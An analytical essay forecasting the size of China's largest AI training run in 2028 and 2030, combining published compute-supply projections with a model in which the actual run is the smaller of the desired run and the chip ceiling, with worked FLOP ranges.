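Most projections of Chinese computing power estimate how much the country could have. A few estimate what a developer could do with it, and forecasting sites ask what a developer will actually do. Each kind needs different deductions to arrive at the size of one training run.

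Epoch AI, which has the most detailed projection of supply, estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, partly with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, it would make around a million in 2028. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. These figures cover one company's yearly production, so every deduction still applies, and a forecaster must also add older chips and other suppliers.

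Blablová and Rahman made a similar estimate in July 2025. They calculated that Huawei's Ascend chips could in theory perform a combined 10²⁸ operations a year, and explained why no developer could get close to that. In 90 days the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 7.4 × 10²⁶ at 30 per cent utilisation. If the largest developer had a tenth of the chips and could free half of those for one training run, the run would use about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

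In two scenarios, China concentrates its computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that China will hold about 12 per cent of world computing power through 2027 and increasingly unify it. Its world total implies about 12 million H100-equivalents for China by the end of 2027, which looks high beside ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million in early 2026. AI Futures Project imagines China putting two thirds of its computing power into one national project. Someone who adopts that scenario should use two thirds as the developer's share, and should not also multiply by 10 per cent to account for the usual dispersal of Chinese chips.

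*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, says that China has enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 of them, and could possibly keep up as American developers move to 300,000 to 500,000. On chips like the H100, 90-day runs of those larger sizes would take 7 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These figures describe possible runs and assume that somebody can gather and connect the chips. They don't account for the chips needed to serve customers and run experiments, or for whether a developer would want to train a model that large.

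Forecasts of what will happen are rarer. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how long China would take to follow. The median forecast among 14 forecasters was 11.6 months, and the middle half ranged from 6.6 to 16.1. If xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first Western model of that size, the median implied a Chinese one around early 2026. No Chinese model has a public training compute estimate that high yet, so the forecasters probably expected one too soon, unless ByteDance has trained one without disclosing it.

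Traders on a play-money market that Mantic copies bet on whether a Chinese training run will pass 10²⁶ FLOP before 2027, and they mentioned prices between 79 and 86 per cent. One trader bet against this happening because DeepSeek-V3's run was 33 times too small to reach that threshold. Some of the traders appear to be bots, and the prices deserve little weight.

| Projection | Possible or expected | Already includes |
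|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on Huawei | Possible national supply | Limits on chip and memory production |
| Blablová and Rahman on Ascend chips | Possible national total | Nothing after chip production |
| AI 2027 | Possible national total | Some pooling of chips |
| AI Futures Project | Possible project | Developer's share |
| CSIS | Possible run | Developer's share and joining the chips |
| Metaculus | Expected run | Everything, including choice |
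| Mantic's market | Expected run | Everything, including choice |

None of these gives an expected size for the largest Chinese run in 2028 or 2030. Lowering the Metaculus forecast because Chinese developers like efficient methods could count that preference twice, since the forecasters may already have taken it into account. The supply projections don't account for developers' choices at all.

### When the desired run meets the ceiling

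A developer's desired run is the one it would choose if it had chips to spare. Its actual run is the smaller of that and its ceiling:

actual run = min(desired run, ceiling)

Choice lowers a forecast only while the desired run is the smaller number, and the two can grow at different speeds. If the desired run starts at a fraction r of the ceiling and grows by a factor d a year while the ceiling grows by a factor c, they meet after

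years = ln(1/r) ÷ ln(d/c)

Suppose the desired run starts at a quarter of the ceiling and grows fivefold a year, as frontier runs have, while the ceiling grows 2.5-fold. The ratio of the run to the ceiling then doubles every year, and the run reaches the ceiling in two years. If the desired run grows only threefold a year, the ratio rises by a fifth a year, and the run takes about seven and a half years to reach the ceiling. The table gives the number of years for other starting ratios, including the two for K3 (against nine months and against 90 days). These figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

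| Yearly growth of the desired run | Starts at 14% of the ceiling | Starts at 25% | Starts at 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10.8 years | 7.6 years | 4.9 years |
| Fourfold | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Fivefold | 2.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

The figure of 2.5 comes from worldwide data. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold. Developers made up some of the difference by training for longer, and presumably also by using faster 8-bit arithmetic and giving the main run a larger share of the supercomputer. They can't keep doing this indefinitely, and once a run reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the ceiling does.

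China's ceilings may grow faster or slower than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power grew faster still, so a successful developer's ceiling can grow faster than the total. But Huawei's output may barely rise between 2026 and 2028. Tighter chip supply makes a developer's choice of run size matter less, because the run it wants reaches the ceiling sooner. If a Chinese developer's ceiling grew only 1.5-fold a year while the run it wanted grew threefold a year, that run would go from a quarter of the ceiling to all of it in two years instead of seven and a half.

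Serving models to users has the same effect. A developer that can free only half its chips for training hits its limit when the desired run reaches half the ceiling. A desired run that starts at a quarter of the ceiling gets there in one year if it grows fivefold a year, and in just under four years if it grows threefold.

So far this concerns one developer, but a single developer willing to go to its limit can set the national record. Suppose company A could do a training run of 10 units but wants one of 2, while company B wants a run of 10 but can only do 4. The largest run in the country would be 4 units, twice the size of A's. If five companies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of going to their limit, the chance that at least one did would be 83 per cent.

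Real companies influence one another, and the company most willing to do a large training run may not have the most chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek now seem eager for larger runs, while ByteDance and Alibaba probably have far more hardware. But chips can move to the company that wants them, as when Alibaba leased some to Moonshot. A forecast of China's largest training run should therefore subtract less for developers choosing to train below their limits than a forecast for a typical developer should.

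### A worked range for 2028 and 2030

Every factor in the chain needs a value, so this table uses round numbers for the chip stocks. They are assumptions, not forecasts of supply. Reaching eight million H100-equivalents by mid-2028 would mean adding slightly more than two million a year to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million. Each range is a judgement and should contain the true value about four times in five.

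| Factor | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| National stock, including chips rented abroad | 8 million (4–16 million) | 20 million (8–50 million) |
| Largest developer's share | 10% (5–20%) | 15% (7.5–30%) |
| Part fit for one large run | 50% (31–80%) | The same |
| Part free of serving and experiments | 50% (31–80%) | The same |
| Length of the run | 120 days (75–190) | The same |
| Utilisation, including lost time | 25% (16–40%) | The same |

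The share is higher for 2030 because some weaker developers may drop out. Multiplying all six high values for 2028 gives a training run 26 times as large as the middle estimate, but all six are very unlikely to be high together. If their errors are independent, the combined range is from about a quarter of the middle estimate to about four times it.

The low estimate for the desired run starts from K3's assumed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026 and grows threefold a year. The high estimate starts from 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a follower seven months behind would have needed without distillation, and grows fivefold a year. ByteDance's rumoured model with 5 trillion parameters would fall between the two starting points.

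| FLOP | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip in the stock on one run | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 5.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest developer's ceiling | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| After serving and experiments | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Desired run, middle estimate | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Actual run, middle estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Actual run, range | 1–8 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁷ |

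The actual training run is limited to the smaller of the run developers want and the run their chips allow. In 2028 these two have the same middle estimate, 5.1 × 10²⁶, but the actual run will usually be smaller than that because it falls below if either one does. Developers' choices therefore lower the middle estimate for the actual run by about 40 per cent, to 3 × 10²⁶. In 2030 they lower it by only about 15 per cent, because by then the run developers want is usually larger than their chips allow.

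The desired run for 2030, 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, may be too high. At the chip prices used for K3, it would cost $11 billion to $21 billion, and few Chinese companies would pay that for one model. But halving the desired run lowers the middle estimate of the actual run only to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will hold 141,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028. If Huawei gave one developer the whole site for 120 days at 25 per cent utilisation, the training run would use 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This rough check comes close to the middle estimate for 2028.

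The same calculation fits 2026 less well. With 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the other 2028 values, the largest developer could have done a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over nine times K3's. Perhaps the companies with the most chips didn't want a run that large, as the method assumes, or ByteDance did one without saying so. The assumed share of 10 per cent may also be too high. If the largest developer has only 3 per cent of the stock, and still does in 2028, the middle estimate for that year falls to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and chips, rather than choice, set the limit in most cases.
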